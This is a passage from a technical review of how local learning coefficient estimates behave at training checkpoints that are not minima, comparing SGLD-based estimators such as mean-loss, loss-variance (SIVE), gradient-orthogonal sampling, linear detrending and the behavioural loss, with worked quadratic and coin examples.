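In one step, the difference between the two gradients can push the chains apart by at most εt(A + ξ)/2, where ξ is an allowance for the noise in the batches. If the chains are already a distance D apart, the loss can add up to εtMD/2, where M is the largest curvature in the region, upward or downward. The restoring force reduces the distance by εγD/2. If γ is greater than tM, the restoring force wins. For a constant step size, the distance after k steps is then at most

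(A + ξ) / (γ/t − M) · (1 − μ^(k−1)), where μ = 1 − (ε/2)·(γ − tM).

The step size must also be small enough that ε(γ − tM) is less than 2. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − kδ, and large enough batches make both δ and ξ arbitrarily small.

A second theorem turns this into a statement about the estimates. It adds the condition that the two losses differ by less than B throughout the region. If Q is the steepest slope of the loss there, the estimates on the real and the effective data differ by at most about

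tQA / (γ/t − M) + 2tB.

Chen and Murfet check the conditions against the settings for Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters: t = 10, γ = 300, a step size of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and 100 steps. With these settings, the condition γ > tM requires the curvature to be below 30 everywhere the chains go. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers. The nearest figure they give is about 150, for an image classifier with 270,000 parameters at the end of training. They consider it feasible to halve t and double γ, but this would only raise the limit to 120.

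If the curvature is at most 20, the chains are no more than about 0.04·A apart after 100 steps at the larger step size, and about 0.005·A apart at the smaller one. With Q = 10, a value based on gradient norms from the training of other large models, the bound on the difference between the estimates is 10·A + 20·B, so it is useful only if A and B are well below 1.

These conditions have to hold over a large region. The noise moves each parameter by about 0.06 in 100 steps at the larger step size. If the sampler moves all 6.9 billion parameters, it ends up about 4,700 units from the checkpoint, so M, A, B and Q have to be valid that far out. The probability in the second theorem is also meaningful for 100 steps only if δ is below about 1/5,000, which requires large batches, but SGLD normally uses small ones. Chen and Murfet acknowledge this weakness and expect the noise to average out over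 many steps.

### How much the theorem explains

The condition γ > tM means the restoring force is stronger than the loss's pull in every direction. In the quadratic model, each direction then contributes less than 1/4 to the estimate, compared with 1/2 for the LLC at a regular minimum. The theorem therefore applies only when the restoring force is too strong for the estimate to come close to the LLC.

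The published curves mostly fall outside the range the proof covers. The limit on the curvature is 4.6 for Hoogland and colleagues' language model, 1 for their regression model, and about 0.0002 with the settings Lau and colleagues used for ResNet18. The proof may be stricter than necessary, because it assumes that curvature always pushes the chains apart. Upward curvature pulls them together, so a sharper proof might need to limit only downward curvature.

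A more basic limitation is that the explanation works only where the gradient of the real loss is already small. If the checkpoint is a minimum of the effective loss L′, its gradient is zero there, and gradient insensitivity then implies that the gradient of the real loss is smaller than A. The theorem does not remove the slope term either. A must be larger than the length of the real loss's gradient at the checkpoint, and Q must be at least as large as that length, so the bound on the difference between the estimates is always larger than t²‖g‖²/γ, which equals the slope term for a linear loss at equilibrium.

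The case for a small B is also weak. Chen and Murfet argue that the dropped modes add little to the loss when contexts are longer than about 33 tokens, but their calculation assumes that all of these modes are exact pairs such as "Hong Kong", for which the effective distribution does not exist.

It is also unproven that a checkpoint from the middle of training is a minimum of any effective loss. Chen and Murfet present the result in their abstract as clarifying why estimates are reliable away from minima, but in the discussion they write that they "do not completely resolve this point" and that it is more reasonable to expect a minimum of the effective loss than of the real one.

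### Temperature as resolution

The bound on the difference between the estimates grows with t. Keeping it fixed as t increases requires lowering A and B by choosing a cutoff that keeps more modes. Chen and Murfet conclude that the temperature controls the level of detail. At a small t, the estimate reflects only the strongest patterns in the data, and as t increases, it also reflects rarer pairs of tokens. However, with γ = 300 and M = 20, raising t from 10 to 14 makes the first part of the bound about ten times larger, and at t = 15 the theorem no longer applies.

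The quadratic model gives a similar result without any condition on M, and it shows how a small t can make estimates stable. Suppose a network has not learned a pattern that occurs in a fraction p of contexts, and that on those contexts the loss has slope 1 and curvature 1 along a direction that affects nothing else. Averaged over all contexts, the slope and curvature are both p. At equilibrium, the slope term is then between tp and 2tp times as large as the curvature term.

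For a pattern that occurs in one context in 1,000, the slope term at t = 10 cancels only 1 to 2% of the curvature term. At t = 72,000, Watanabe's choice for a million examples, the slope term is 72 to 144 times as large as the curvature term, and the pattern's contribution is strongly negative. A small t can therefore make a network with many unlearned rare patterns appear to be at a minimum. This calculation supports Chen and Murfet's intuition, but it assumes that each pattern has its own direction. If many unlearned patterns push the same parameters in the same direction, their slopes add up and the slope term is much larger.

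### Samplers that cannot move far

A simpler explanation, which needs no second dataset, is that the slope is real but the sampler does not move far enough down it to change the estimate much. Either the chain is too short or the restoring force stops it. By the finite-chain formula, drift along a flat direction takes about 2/(εγ) steps to reach equilibrium, so we can tell from the published settings which of the two is responsible.

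| Experiment | Steps run | Steps to settle in flat directions | Share of the equilibrium drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, language | 200 | 20 | nearly 100% |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression | 5,000 | 100 | nearly 100% |
| Chen and Murfet, Pythia-6.9B, ε = 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 67 | 78% |
| Chen and Murfet, Pythia-6.9B, ε = 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 670 | 14% |
| *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* | 6,000 | 10,000 | 45% |
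| Cullen and colleagues | 700 | 4,000 | 16% |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | 3,000 | 10 million | 0.03% |

The chains in Hoogland and colleagues' models ran long enough to drift away from the checkpoint, unlike the ResNet18 chains, but the restoring force kept them near it. This fits their remark that the estimates are stable when the localization is sufficient.

Researchers have seen samplers move downhill under some settings. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* lists as a known pitfall that the sampler can in effect train the model when γ is small and t is large. The opposite pitfall occurs when γ is large and t is small. The loss then stays so close to its value at the checkpoint that noise dominates the difference. Cai found negative estimates early in training, so estimates at checkpoints partway through training are not always stable. Their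 stability depends at least partly on the sampler's settings.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The two explanations can both be true, since a small gradient and a sampler that hardly moves each reduce the slope term. But they imply different results when the sampler can move more freely. At a minimum of a quadratic loss, a longer chain, a weaker restoring force or a larger t can only raise the estimate or leave it unchanged.

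| Change to the sampler | If the checkpoint is close to an effective minimum | If limited movement hides a real slope |
|---|---|---|
| Longer chain | The estimate rises, then levels off | It falls once the curved directions have settled, until the restoring force stops the drift |
| Smaller γ | It rises or stays the same | It falls if the restoring force was the limit, and hardly changes if the chain length was |
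| Larger t | It rises, then falls once unlearned patterns count | It may rise at first, then falls as the slope term grows |

Changing the temperature is the least useful of these tests, because both explanations predict an eventual fall. The best test is to increase the chain length and lower γ while keeping t fixed. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression model, a longer chain alone would be uninformative, since the drift already reaches equilibrium after a few hundred steps. Lowering γ from 67 to 6.7 would make the slope term in flat directions ten times larger, taking it from −4 to −40 if the squared gradient length is 0.06. The same change at the final checkpoint would serve as a control, because a weak restoring force can also let the chain escape to a better solution.

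There seems to be no published experiment that does this across training. Chen and Murfet write that researchers have not studied the effect of temperature in transformers well, apart from tuning. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that the estimates appear sensitive to temperature in practice.

*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026), which measures networks before and after grokking, has the closest test of chain length. About nine times as much sampling gave the same ratio between the estimates before and after the transition, within the variation between random seeds. But flat directions settle in about 7 steps at the settings used for one task (step size 0.001, γ = 300) and about 200 steps at those used for the other (step size 0.0001, γ = 100). The standard chains already had 1,100 steps, so longer chains would give the same estimate whether or not there was a slope.

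Cai's sweep of the radius did vary γ in the middle of training. The late rise in the estimate was about nine times larger at the largest radius than at the smallest, where γ was 64 times stronger. A slope in flat directions alone would have made this ratio about 64, so drift along those directions cannot fully explain the rise. The rest could come from real changes in curvature or from gradients along curved directions, whose slope terms hardly depend on γ.

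A more direct test of Chen and Murfet's explanation would use an artificial language with a small vocabulary, for which one can calculate every mode exactly. Researchers could save checkpoints during training and check whether the gradient on the effective data vanishes at any cutoff. They could then run the sampler on both the real and the effective data and compare the estimates, including at settings where γ is smaller than tM and the theorem gives no guarantee.

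## Can the slope's effect be removed while keeping the training loss?

On a slope, the sampler drifts to points with lower loss than the checkpoint, so the estimate comes out too low. Researchers have tried blocking the drift, changing the reference loss and doing without a reference loss. These proposals all keep the ordinary training loss, but none measures quite the same thing as the original estimator.

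### Sampling at right angles to the gradient

*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* describes an October 2023 hackathon project in which a team trained networks of about 500 to 8,000 neurons to add two numbers modulo a prime p. At the end of training, the ordinary estimates were close to 8p, twice the 4p that the team expected for the simplest solution. At p = 53, the largest modulus, different runs learned between four and seven separate circuits for addition, but their estimates differed by only about 10%. The team also trained networks to memorize random tables of results, and those estimates grew roughly with p².

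The team then estimated the coefficient at checkpoints from earlier in training. To keep the sampler from moving to a region of lower loss, they confined it to the hyperplane through the checkpoint perpendicular to the gradient there, which they computed once before sampling. The checkpoint is a critical point of the loss within this hyperplane. The estimates closely followed the loss on held-out validation examples, even though the sampler used only training examples. The team concluded that the estimates reflect the change from memorizing to generalizing.

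This is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about the restriction itself, because the team also adjusted the temperature in the same experiments and reports no figures for the same checkpoints without the restriction. The team also warns that these estimates were much more sensitive to the sampler's settings than estimates at minima. They did not use the safeguard of Chen and colleagues, who ran ten chains from each critical point and discarded any chain with more than 5% of its samples below that point's loss.

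In the quadratic model, the restriction makes the slope term exactly zero, because every displacement x in the hyperplane satisfies g·x = 0. The estimate is then the sum of the curvature terms for the d − 1 directions within the hyperplane. If no direction curves downward, Cauchy's interlacing theorem for eigenvalues implies that this sum is lower than the sum over all d directions by less than ½. In the earlier example with one curved direction and one sloping direction with no curvature, the estimate at γ = 1 changes from −99.5 to 0.495.

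The new estimate describes the surface of equal loss that touches the hyperplane at the checkpoint. In directions where this surface bends downhill, the loss rises along the hyperplane, and the direction contributes up to ½. In directions where it bends uphill, the loss falls and the contribution is negative.

Both cases occur in a network with two parameters, u and v, that computes the product uv and has loss ½(1 − uv)². The minima form the curve uv = 1, and the LLC is ½ at each of them. At a checkpoint with u = v, moving at right angles to the gradient raises one parameter and lowers the other by the same amount. The second derivative of the loss in this direction is 1 − uv.

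- If uv = 0.5, the loss curves upward. With t = 100 and γ = 1, the restricted estimate is 0.49.
- If uv = 1.5, the loss curves downward. The sampler reaches the curve of minima after moving one unit, and the estimate is about −12.

The second checkpoint is an ordinary point on a slope, and the restriction has not stopped the sampler from finding a much lower loss.

Unlike the LLC, the result also depends on how one parametrizes the network. Stretching the axes does not move the hyperplane, because it consists of the displacements that leave the loss unchanged to first order, but a nonlinear change of parameters bends it. If the same small network is parametrized by log u and log v instead of u and v, moving at right angles to the gradient keeps the product uv exactly constant. The loss then does not change, and the restricted estimate is 0 at both checkpoints instead of 0.49 and −12.

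### Changing the reference loss

Another proposal keeps the same sampler but subtracts a different reference loss. This shifts the estimate by t times the difference between the old and new reference losses, so when t is large, even a small difference can have a large effect.

In the quadratic model, the natural replacement is the lowest loss along the curved directions. In a direction with curvature h and gradient g, this adds t·g²/(2h) to the estimate. What remains of the slope's effect is

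t·g²·γ² / ( 2h·(th + γ)² ),

which is tiny when γ is much smaller than th. The estimator then measures the curvature of the valley floor below the checkpoint, which is a reasonable quantity but a property of a different point. In a flat direction with a slope, the quadratic model has no floor, so the reference depends on how far down one looks. In a real network, nobody knows the floor's loss either.

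Cai compared three references that one can actually compute, using the same chains for all of them. The first is the loss at the checkpoint. The next is the lowest loss that the sampler recorded on its own path. The last is the lowest loss that the sampler recorded around the final checkpoint of the same training run. These are the averages over the five MNIST classifiers, with t = 10,000:

| Passes through the data | Checkpoint loss as reference | Lowest loss on the path | Lowest loss on the final checkpoint's path |
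|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15,513 | 319 | 7,069 |
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,322 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 |

After one pass, the average sampled loss was about 0.477. The three estimates differ only because they subtract different reference losses from it, about 0.793, 0.453 and 0.045. Complexity appears to grow during training if the reference is the checkpoint's loss, but to shrink with either of the other two.

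The path minimum always gives a positive estimate, but it measures the spread of the sampled losses more than the complexity of the network. In high dimensions, the sampler almost never gets close to the minimum loss. For example, at a regular minimum with λ = 1000, t times the excess loss has a mean of 1000 and a standard deviation of only about 32, so the lowest of many thousands of samples is still about 870. Subtracting that from the mean leaves about 130, or roughly four standard deviations. Cai's figures fit this pattern. At all four checkpoints in the table, the path-minimum estimate is 3.8 to 4.3 times the standard deviation of t times the recorded loss.

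Noise in the measured losses also inflates the path-minimum estimate. Cai tested this on u² and u²·v², which both have a coefficient of ½, by adding random noise to every loss evaluation. The path-minimum estimate was 11.0 for both functions. Taking the minimum selects an evaluation where noise lowered the loss, and multiplying by t = 10,000 turns an error of 0.001 into 10.

Using the final checkpoint's path has the opposite weakness. It adds to the estimate all the loss reduction still to come in training, so the estimate falls as the loss falls, whatever happens to the geometry. The reference of 0.045 is higher than the final network's own loss of 0.016 because the sampler never returned to a loss that low.

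Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, suggest a different reference that needs no known minimum. They average the network's predicted probabilities over the Bayesian posterior at β = 1, compute the loss of these averaged predictions, and subtract it from the average loss at β = 1/log n. They report lower bias and variance than earlier estimators on a normal distribution and on a mixture of two Poisson distributions.

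Takio and Suzuki designed this method for a whole model rather than the neighbourhood of a checkpoint, and did not test it on a slope. With a restoring force added, the quadratic model predicts a large upward bias. On a slope with no curvature, the sampler drifts log n times further down at β = 1 than at β = 1/log n, so the reference loss is too low. The bias is at least (log n − 1)·t²g²/γ, which for a million examples is about 13 times the size of the original slope term.

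### Estimating from the variance of the loss

One can avoid the reference loss altogether by measuring how much the sampled loss fluctuates. The gamma distribution that the excess loss follows at a minimum has variance λ/t², so multiplying the variance by t² gives

λ̂ = t² · (variance of Lₙ under the local posterior).

Adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance, so the loss at the checkpoint drops out.

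Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, derived this estimator from an earlier one by Watanabe. The real log canonical threshold is another name for the learning coefficient. Watanabe's estimator compares the average total loss at two temperatures:

λ̂ = n · (average loss at β₁ − average loss at β₂) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

The reference loss cancels in the subtraction. However, the two averages are hard to tell apart when the temperatures are close, and there is no obvious rule for choosing the temperatures. Imai let β₂ approach β₁, which turns the ratio into a derivative. By a standard identity of statistical physics, the derivative of the average loss with respect to temperature is proportional to the variance of the loss, so a single chain is enough to estimate it.

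Imai proved that if β = c/log n for any positive constant c, this estimate converges to the true coefficient as n grows. Its leading random error, which comes from the dataset, is half as large as the mean-loss estimate's. The error still shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so Imai recommends averaging over several simulated datasets where possible.

Imai tested the estimator by fitting a mixture of two normal distributions to data drawn from a single normal distribution, for which the coefficient is ¾. Over 1,000 simulations, the estimates averaged 0.835 with 50 data points and 0.764 with 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 in both cases. Watanabe's estimator did almost as well when the two values of β differed by a factor of two. When they differed by only 10%, its standard deviation at 1,000 data points was 0.89, which is larger than the coefficient.

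Takio and Suzuki, by contrast, say that Imai's estimates were highly variable in their preliminary experiments. The mean-loss estimator is still common. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which studies networks trained to satisfy differential equations, mentions both alternatives but uses the mean loss. It notes that the mean-loss estimate is positive because the checkpoint is a local minimum. On a slope, the estimate may not be positive.

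Removing the reference loss does not remove the slope. Cai derives the variance estimate in the quadratic model:

½·tr[ (tHΣ)² ] + t²γ²·gᵀΣ³g, where Σ = (tH + γI)⁻¹.

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix. For one direction with curvature h and gradient g, this is

½ · ( th / (th + γ) )² + t²γ²g² / (th + γ)³.

The first part counts curved directions, much like the curvature term of the mean-loss estimate. It approaches ½ when th is much larger than γ, but it is smaller than the curvature term at intermediate values of th. At th = γ, it is 0.125 instead of 0.25.

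The second part, the slope's effect, is never negative. In a curved direction with a weak restoring force, it is about γ²g²/(t·h³), which is almost zero. With t = 10,000, h = 1, γ = 1 and g = 0.1, it is about 0.000001, whereas the slope term of the mean-loss estimate is −50. The sampler settles at the bottom of the parabola, where the shape does not depend on where the chain started. The variance estimator therefore gives the curvature at the bottom without requiring the loss there.

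In a flat direction, the second part is t²g²/γ, the same size as the slope term of the mean-loss estimate but positive. The sampler's random movement up and down the slope makes the loss fluctuate, and these fluctuations wrongly add to the complexity estimate. A slope that made the old estimate −100 makes the new one +100. This error is harder to notice because a large positive estimate looks like an ordinary result.

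Averaging the mean-loss estimate and the variance estimate cancels their errors in flat directions, but keeps half of the mean-loss estimate's error in curved directions. Comparing the two estimates is more useful. At a regular minimum they should be close if the restoring force is weak compared with the curvature, and a large gap between them is a sign of a slope or a saddle point.

Downward curvature also contributes positively to the variance estimate, rather than negatively as in the mean-loss estimate. A direction with curvature −h contributes ½·(th/(γ − th))². With t = 100 and h = 1, this is 0.5 at γ = 200, 50 at γ = 110 and 5,000 at γ = 101. The variance estimate can therefore make a saddle point look extremely complex, whereas the mean-loss estimate makes it look too simple or gives a negative number.

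These formulas assume equilibrium. For a short chain on a linear loss, let S = t²‖g‖²εk/2, the upper bound on the slope's effect from the discussion of chain length. With every step kept, the slope lowers the mean-loss estimate by about S/2 and raises the variance estimate by about S/3 + S²/12. The squared term comes from the steady drift, which spreads the recorded losses even without noise. The two errors are about 0.5 and 0.42 at S = 1, and 30 and 320 at S = 60. Discarding the first part of the chain shrinks the squared term, because the sampler then moves less far during recording. Without a long burn-in, the variance estimator can be much worse than the mean-loss estimator on a steep slope.

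### Subtracting the noise of the batches

In a neural network, the program usually measures the loss on a different small batch at each step. The resulting noise averages out of the mean loss over a long chain, but it adds to the variance of the loss, which the estimator multiplies by t².

Cai's Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE) measures this noise and subtracts it. The procedure is:

1. Run SGLD from the checkpoint with the usual restoring force.
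2. At each step after the burn-in, draw N fresh batches and compute the loss on each at the same parameters.
3. Record the average of these N losses and their variance.
4. Compute the variance of the recorded averages along the chain.
5. Subtract the noise that remains in the averages, which is the mean of the recorded variances divided by N.
6. Multiply by t².

The batches that measure the loss must be separate from those that provide the gradients. Otherwise a batch that happens to give a low loss could also influence where the sampler goes next. Subtracting within-group variance from between-group variance is a classical statistical method, and Cai's contribution is to apply it to a single chain of sampled parameters.

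Cai proves that for any fixed path of the sampler, the expected result equals t² times the variance of the full-data loss along that path. The proof requires the evaluation batches to be independent of one another and of the path, and their errors to average to zero. The amount of noise may differ from point to point, and the sampler does not have to be at equilibrium.

This guarantee is useful but covers only the measurement. The path may still misrepresent the local posterior because of a large step size, noisy gradients or a short chain. Cai points out that the guarantee also doesn't remove the slope's effect. A sampler moving up and down a slope produces real variation in the full-data loss, which SIVE correctly preserves. The guarantee also fails if one replaces negative results with zero. In a test with N = 2, this replacement helped raise the average to 1.83 for a function whose coefficient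 is ½.

The correction works well on the same two test functions as before. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.002 per evaluation, and Cai used N = 64. The leftover noise variance, 0.002²/64, is multiplied by t² = 10⁸, so it should add 6.25 to the variance estimate.

| Estimate | u² | u²·v² |
|---|---|---|
| Variance without noise correction | 6.83 ± 0.03 | 6.68 ± 0.09 |
| SIVE | 0.58 ± 0.04 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |
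| Expected value at these settings | 0.554 | 0.425 |

As in Cai's sweeps, the finite step size raises the first expected value above ½ and the finite temperature lowers the second. The second value leaves out the effect of the step size, which has no exact formula in the singular case. The test shows that SIVE removes batch noise when a sampler explores the bottom of a valley, but it does not cover checkpoints with a lasting slope.

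### What SIVE found on MNIST

Cai then applied SIVE to the five image classifiers at every checkpoint from the start to the hundredth pass through the data. At each sampler step, the program evaluated 512 batches of 64 images, or 32,768 images in total, compared with 1,024 for the gradient. Computing the exact loss on the full dataset of 60,000 images would have meant processing less than twice as many images and left no batch noise to subtract. The method is more attractive when the dataset is too large to compute the exact loss at each step.

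| Passes through the data | Variance without correction | SIVE | Share of the variance due to batch noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,709 | 4,650 | 19% |
| 1 | 3,084 | 1,385 | 55.1% |
| 40 | 801 | 180 | 77.5% |
| 100 | 559 | 228 | 59.2% |

In all five networks, SIVE fell by 86 to 88% from its value after the first pass to its lowest point, between the 37th and 49th passes, then rose by 28.5 to 39.4% by the end. The uncorrected variance kept falling, by 242 on average between passes 40 and 100, but the noise fell by 290, so the difference between them rose by 48. Starting from any other pass between 30 and 60 gives an average rise of 42 to 53.

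The correction matters, since batch noise made up most of the uncorrected variance at three of the four checkpoints in the table. It is less clear what the rise in SIVE means, partly because the sampler moved each parameter by about the typical size of a weight. The sampled networks were therefore about as far from the checkpoint as the checkpoint was from the origin, so the estimate is hardly local.

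SIVE also depends on the radius, as Cai's sweep over four radii shows:

| Radius relative to weight size | Pass 1 | Pass 40 | Pass 100 | Change from 40 to 100 | Same change after linear detrending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,170 | 65 | 70 | +5.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 1,385 | 180 | 228 | +48 | −65 |
| 2 | 1,485 | 463 | 564 | +101 | −818 |
| 4 | 1,246 | 840 | 894 | +53 | −8,999 |

The rise occurred in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and radius, but its size varies widely. At pass 40, SIVE is 13 times as large at the largest radius as at the smallest, so no single one of these values can be the network's complexity. SIVE after the first pass hardly depends on the radius, although an exactly linear loss would make it grow 64-fold from the smallest radius to the largest. By then the sampler had moved so far that the slope at the checkpoint no longer described the loss around the sampler.

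The last column comes from Cai's attempt to separate the slope from the curvature by linear detrending. The program computed the full-data gradient g at the checkpoint, subtracted g·(w − w*) from each recorded loss, and applied SIVE to the result. The rise between passes 40 and 100 then disappeared from the averages at every radius, and only 3 of the 20 combinations still showed it.

It would be wrong to conclude that the slope caused the whole rise. The detrended changes vary so much between networks that their standard deviation is about as large as the average or larger at every radius. Detrending also has a flaw that the quadratic model makes visible. It changes the measurement but not the sampler, which still drifts downhill. In a curved direction, the slope then contributes

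t⁴h²g² / (th + γ)³,

which is about t·g²/h when γ is small. With t = 10,000, h = 1 and g = 0.1, this is 100, whereas without detrending the slope contributed almost nothing. Detrending therefore removes the slope's effect in flat directions and creates a new one in curved directions.

A straight line also describes the loss poorly at these distances, as Cai's figures for the radius equal to the weight size show. The change of +48 is the sum of −65 from the detrended loss, −167 from the linear part, and +280 from the covariance between the two. Because the covariance is so large, neither part can be interpreted on its own. Since a variance cannot be negative, the fall of 167 also implies that the linear part's scaled variance was at least 167 at pass 40, almost as much as the whole SIVE value of 180. The gradient was thus still large enough to matter, even though the loss had fallen from 0.79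 to 0.07.

Cai therefore presents SIVE as a diagnostic at a stated radius, not as an estimate of the LLC or of pure curvature. The evidence comes from a single-author preprint of June 2026 about one small architecture on one dataset. Cai declares that generative AI tools helped with the framing, derivations, proofs, software and text, but did not generate the experimental data. The quadratic formulas follow in a few lines from the variance of a Gaussian, so readers can check them by hand. The experimental results need independent replication, and Cai has published the code for this.

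### Subtracting the linear part from the sampler as well

The flaw in detrending suggests an obvious repair, which is to subtract the linear part in both places. There seems to be no published estimator that does this. It would sample from

exp( −t·[ L(w) − g·(w − w*) ] − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

and average L(w) − g·(w − w*) − L(w*) instead of L(w) − L(w*). In practice, one would compute the full-data gradient once per checkpoint, subtract it from every batch gradient during sampling, and subtract the corresponding amount from every recorded loss. The added cost is small.

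The modified loss has zero gradient at the checkpoint, so in the quadratic model the estimate is exactly the sum of the curvature terms over all directions, with no slope term. The following example compares this estimate with the other proposals at t = 100. One direction has curvature 1 and no gradient, another has curvature 1 and a gradient of 0.2, and the third is flat with a gradient of 0.1. If the gradient were zero, the LLC would be 1.

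| Estimator | γ = 1 | γ = 10 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, with the checkpoint's loss as reference | −101 | −11.1 | −2.0 |
| Variance of the loss | 101 | 10.9 | 1.75 |
| Variance after detrending the measurement only | 4.86 | 3.83 | 0.75 |
| Mean loss, sampling at right angles to the gradient | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Mean loss, linear part subtracted in both places | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

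The last two rows are close to 1 when the restoring force is weak, and neither depends on the size of the gradient. The variance estimate at γ = 100 is positive and of the right order of magnitude, but more than half of it comes from the slope.

Linear subtraction looks better in this example than it would in a real network, because the example's loss is exactly quadratic. A real network's loss does not keep rising at the same rate uphill. If it levels off, the subtracted line keeps growing, so the modified loss falls without limit and the sampler drifts uphill. In the extreme case, where the loss is completely flat outside the checkpoint's immediate surroundings, the sampler settles about tg/γ uphill and the estimate is again about −t²g²/γ. With t = 100, g = 0.1 and γ = 1, the distance is 10 and the estimate is −100. Linear subtraction therefore still needs a restoring force strong enough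 to keep the sampler where the linear approximation is accurate. Cai's detrended figures suggest that radii of twice the weight size or more are far too large for this.

As in the hyperplane method, the estimate also depends on the parametrization, because a nonlinear change of parameters mixes the gradient into the second derivatives wherever the gradient is not zero. At the earlier checkpoint of the network that computes u·v, where u = v and uv = 0.5, the quadratic model with t = 100 and γ = 1 gives an estimate of 0.98 in the parameters u and v. In log u and log v, all second derivatives of the loss at this point are zero, so the estimate is 0. At a true minimum, the LLC is ½ in both parametrizations.

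Subtracting a linear function leaves every second derivative unchanged, so if the loss curves downward in some direction at the checkpoint, the modified loss has a saddle point there instead of a minimum. The estimate can then still be negative or have no equilibrium value.

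## Can the loss be changed so that every checkpoint is a minimum?

A more radical correction replaces the training loss with the distance between each sampled network's outputs and the checkpoint's own outputs, whether or not the checkpoint's outputs are correct. The sampler, the restoring force and the checkpoint w* stay the same. The distance is zero at w* and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum of the new loss.

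Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this the behavioural loss. If f(x, w) is the output of a network with parameters w on input x, the loss is

L_B(w) = (1/n) · Σ ‖f(xᵢ, w) − f(xᵢ, w*)‖².

The squared difference is an arbitrary choice. Any other measure will do if it is never negative and is zero only when the outputs agree on every input. One suggestion for language models is the KL divergence, which is the average of log p(y | x, w*) − log p(y | x, w) over outputs y drawn from the predictions of the checkpoint w*.

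Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to count the ways to change a network's parameters without changing the function it computes. The ordinary LLC is unsuitable because it is defined only at a minimum and because it groups together networks that compute different functions but have the same average loss.

The estimator becomes simpler, because the reference loss is zero:

λ̂ = t · (average of L_B under the local posterior),

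where the local posterior now uses L_B in place of the training loss. The program keeps a frozen copy of the checkpoint and runs it on the same inputs as the sampled network. It needs no labels, and the estimate can never be negative.

### Why the conditions hold

With the KL divergence, changing the loss amounts to relabelling the data with the checkpoint's own predictions. The network reproduces these labels exactly at w = w*, so the checkpoint is a global minimum and the relative finite variance condition holds. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* also replaces the data, using an effective data distribution, but a checkpoint need not be a minimum of the resulting loss.

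The checkpoint minimizes the behavioural loss on every input, so the gradient there is zero on every batch. The training loss, by contrast, has a small gradient on individual batches even at a true minimum, because of sampling noise.

Under the behavioural loss, a sampler can still move to a point with the same loss and a smaller coefficient, which makes the estimate too low.

In the quadratic model, the second derivatives of the KL divergence at the checkpoint form the Fisher information matrix, F. The estimate is then

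½ · tr[ tF·(tF + γI)⁻¹ ] = ½ · Σ tμ / (tμ + γ),

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues μ of F. None of them is negative, so each direction contributes between 0 and ½ and the total lies between 0 and d/2. There is no slope term and no downward curvature. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* points out that the formula is half the effective number of well-determined parameters, a quantity that David MacKay introduced in 1992.

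As t grows, the formula approaches half the rank of F, which can be lower than the true coefficient. For example, a network that computes w² has F = 0 at w = 0, so the formula gives 0, but its behavioural loss is w⁴, which has a coefficient of 1/4. *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient* argues that, in general, the coefficient is at least half the rank and at most half the rank plus 1/4 for each remaining direction. A sampler that uses the actual behavioural loss is also affected by the fourth-order terms that the formula omits.

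### A biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9. The model has a single parameter w, the log-odds of heads, so it gives heads the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The best value is w = log 9, about 2.2, and the checkpoint is w = 0, which corresponds to a fair coin.

At the checkpoint, the training loss has gradient −0.4 and curvature 0.25. With t = 100 and γ = 1, the curvature term is 0.48 and the slope term is −31.95, so the quadratic formula gives about −31.5. The minimum is too far from the checkpoint for this formula to be accurate, and numerical integration over the local posterior gives −36.2. This is close to −36.8, which is −t times the difference in loss between the checkpoint and the minimum.

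The behavioural loss is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin with log-odds w, which equals log cosh(w/2), or about w²/8 near the checkpoint. The quadratic approximation gives a coefficient of 0.481, and numerical integration gives 0.483. Both are close to 1/2, the coefficient of a regular model with one parameter.

The behavioural loss ½(uv − u*v*)² also does better on the network that computes u·v. Sampling at right angles to the gradient gave an estimate that changed with the checkpoint and the parametrization. With the behavioural loss, the quadratic model's estimates are between 0.49 and 0.50 at both checkpoints, whether the parameters are u and v or their logarithms.

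### What the change gives up

The behavioural estimate does not depend on whether the network's outputs are right. At w = 0 it is 0.48 whether the real coin lands heads 90% of the time, 60% of the time or never. The training-loss estimate does change with the error, since the quadratic formula gives −1.5 when the true chance of heads is 0.6 and 0.48 when the coin is fair. The behavioural estimate is computed in the same way for an untrained network, a network trained on random labels and a network that solves its task, so it can't be used to tell good solutions from bad ones.

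The estimate also no longer describes the Bayesian posterior given the real data. After 1,000 tosses with 900 heads, the data are about e³⁶⁸ times as probable under w = 2.2 as under w = 0, so the posterior has almost no weight near the checkpoint. The estimate of 0.48 describes the posterior given tosses of a fair coin.

The main theoretical reason to follow the LLC during training is the free-energy formula, which holds only at minima of the loss defined by the data. Inserting the behavioural coefficient of a checkpoint on a slope does not make the formula valid there, because most of the posterior weight in the checkpoint's neighbourhood lies at the downhill edge. A rise in the behavioural estimate may mean that the network's function now depends on more of its parameters, but the theory does not predict that training should favour or avoid this.

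### When the two losses agree

For squared error, one can write the excess training loss as the behavioural loss plus a term that contains the checkpoint's errors:

L(w) − L(w*) = L_B(w) + (2/n) · Σ (f(xᵢ, w) − f(xᵢ, w*)) · (f(xᵢ, w*) − yᵢ).

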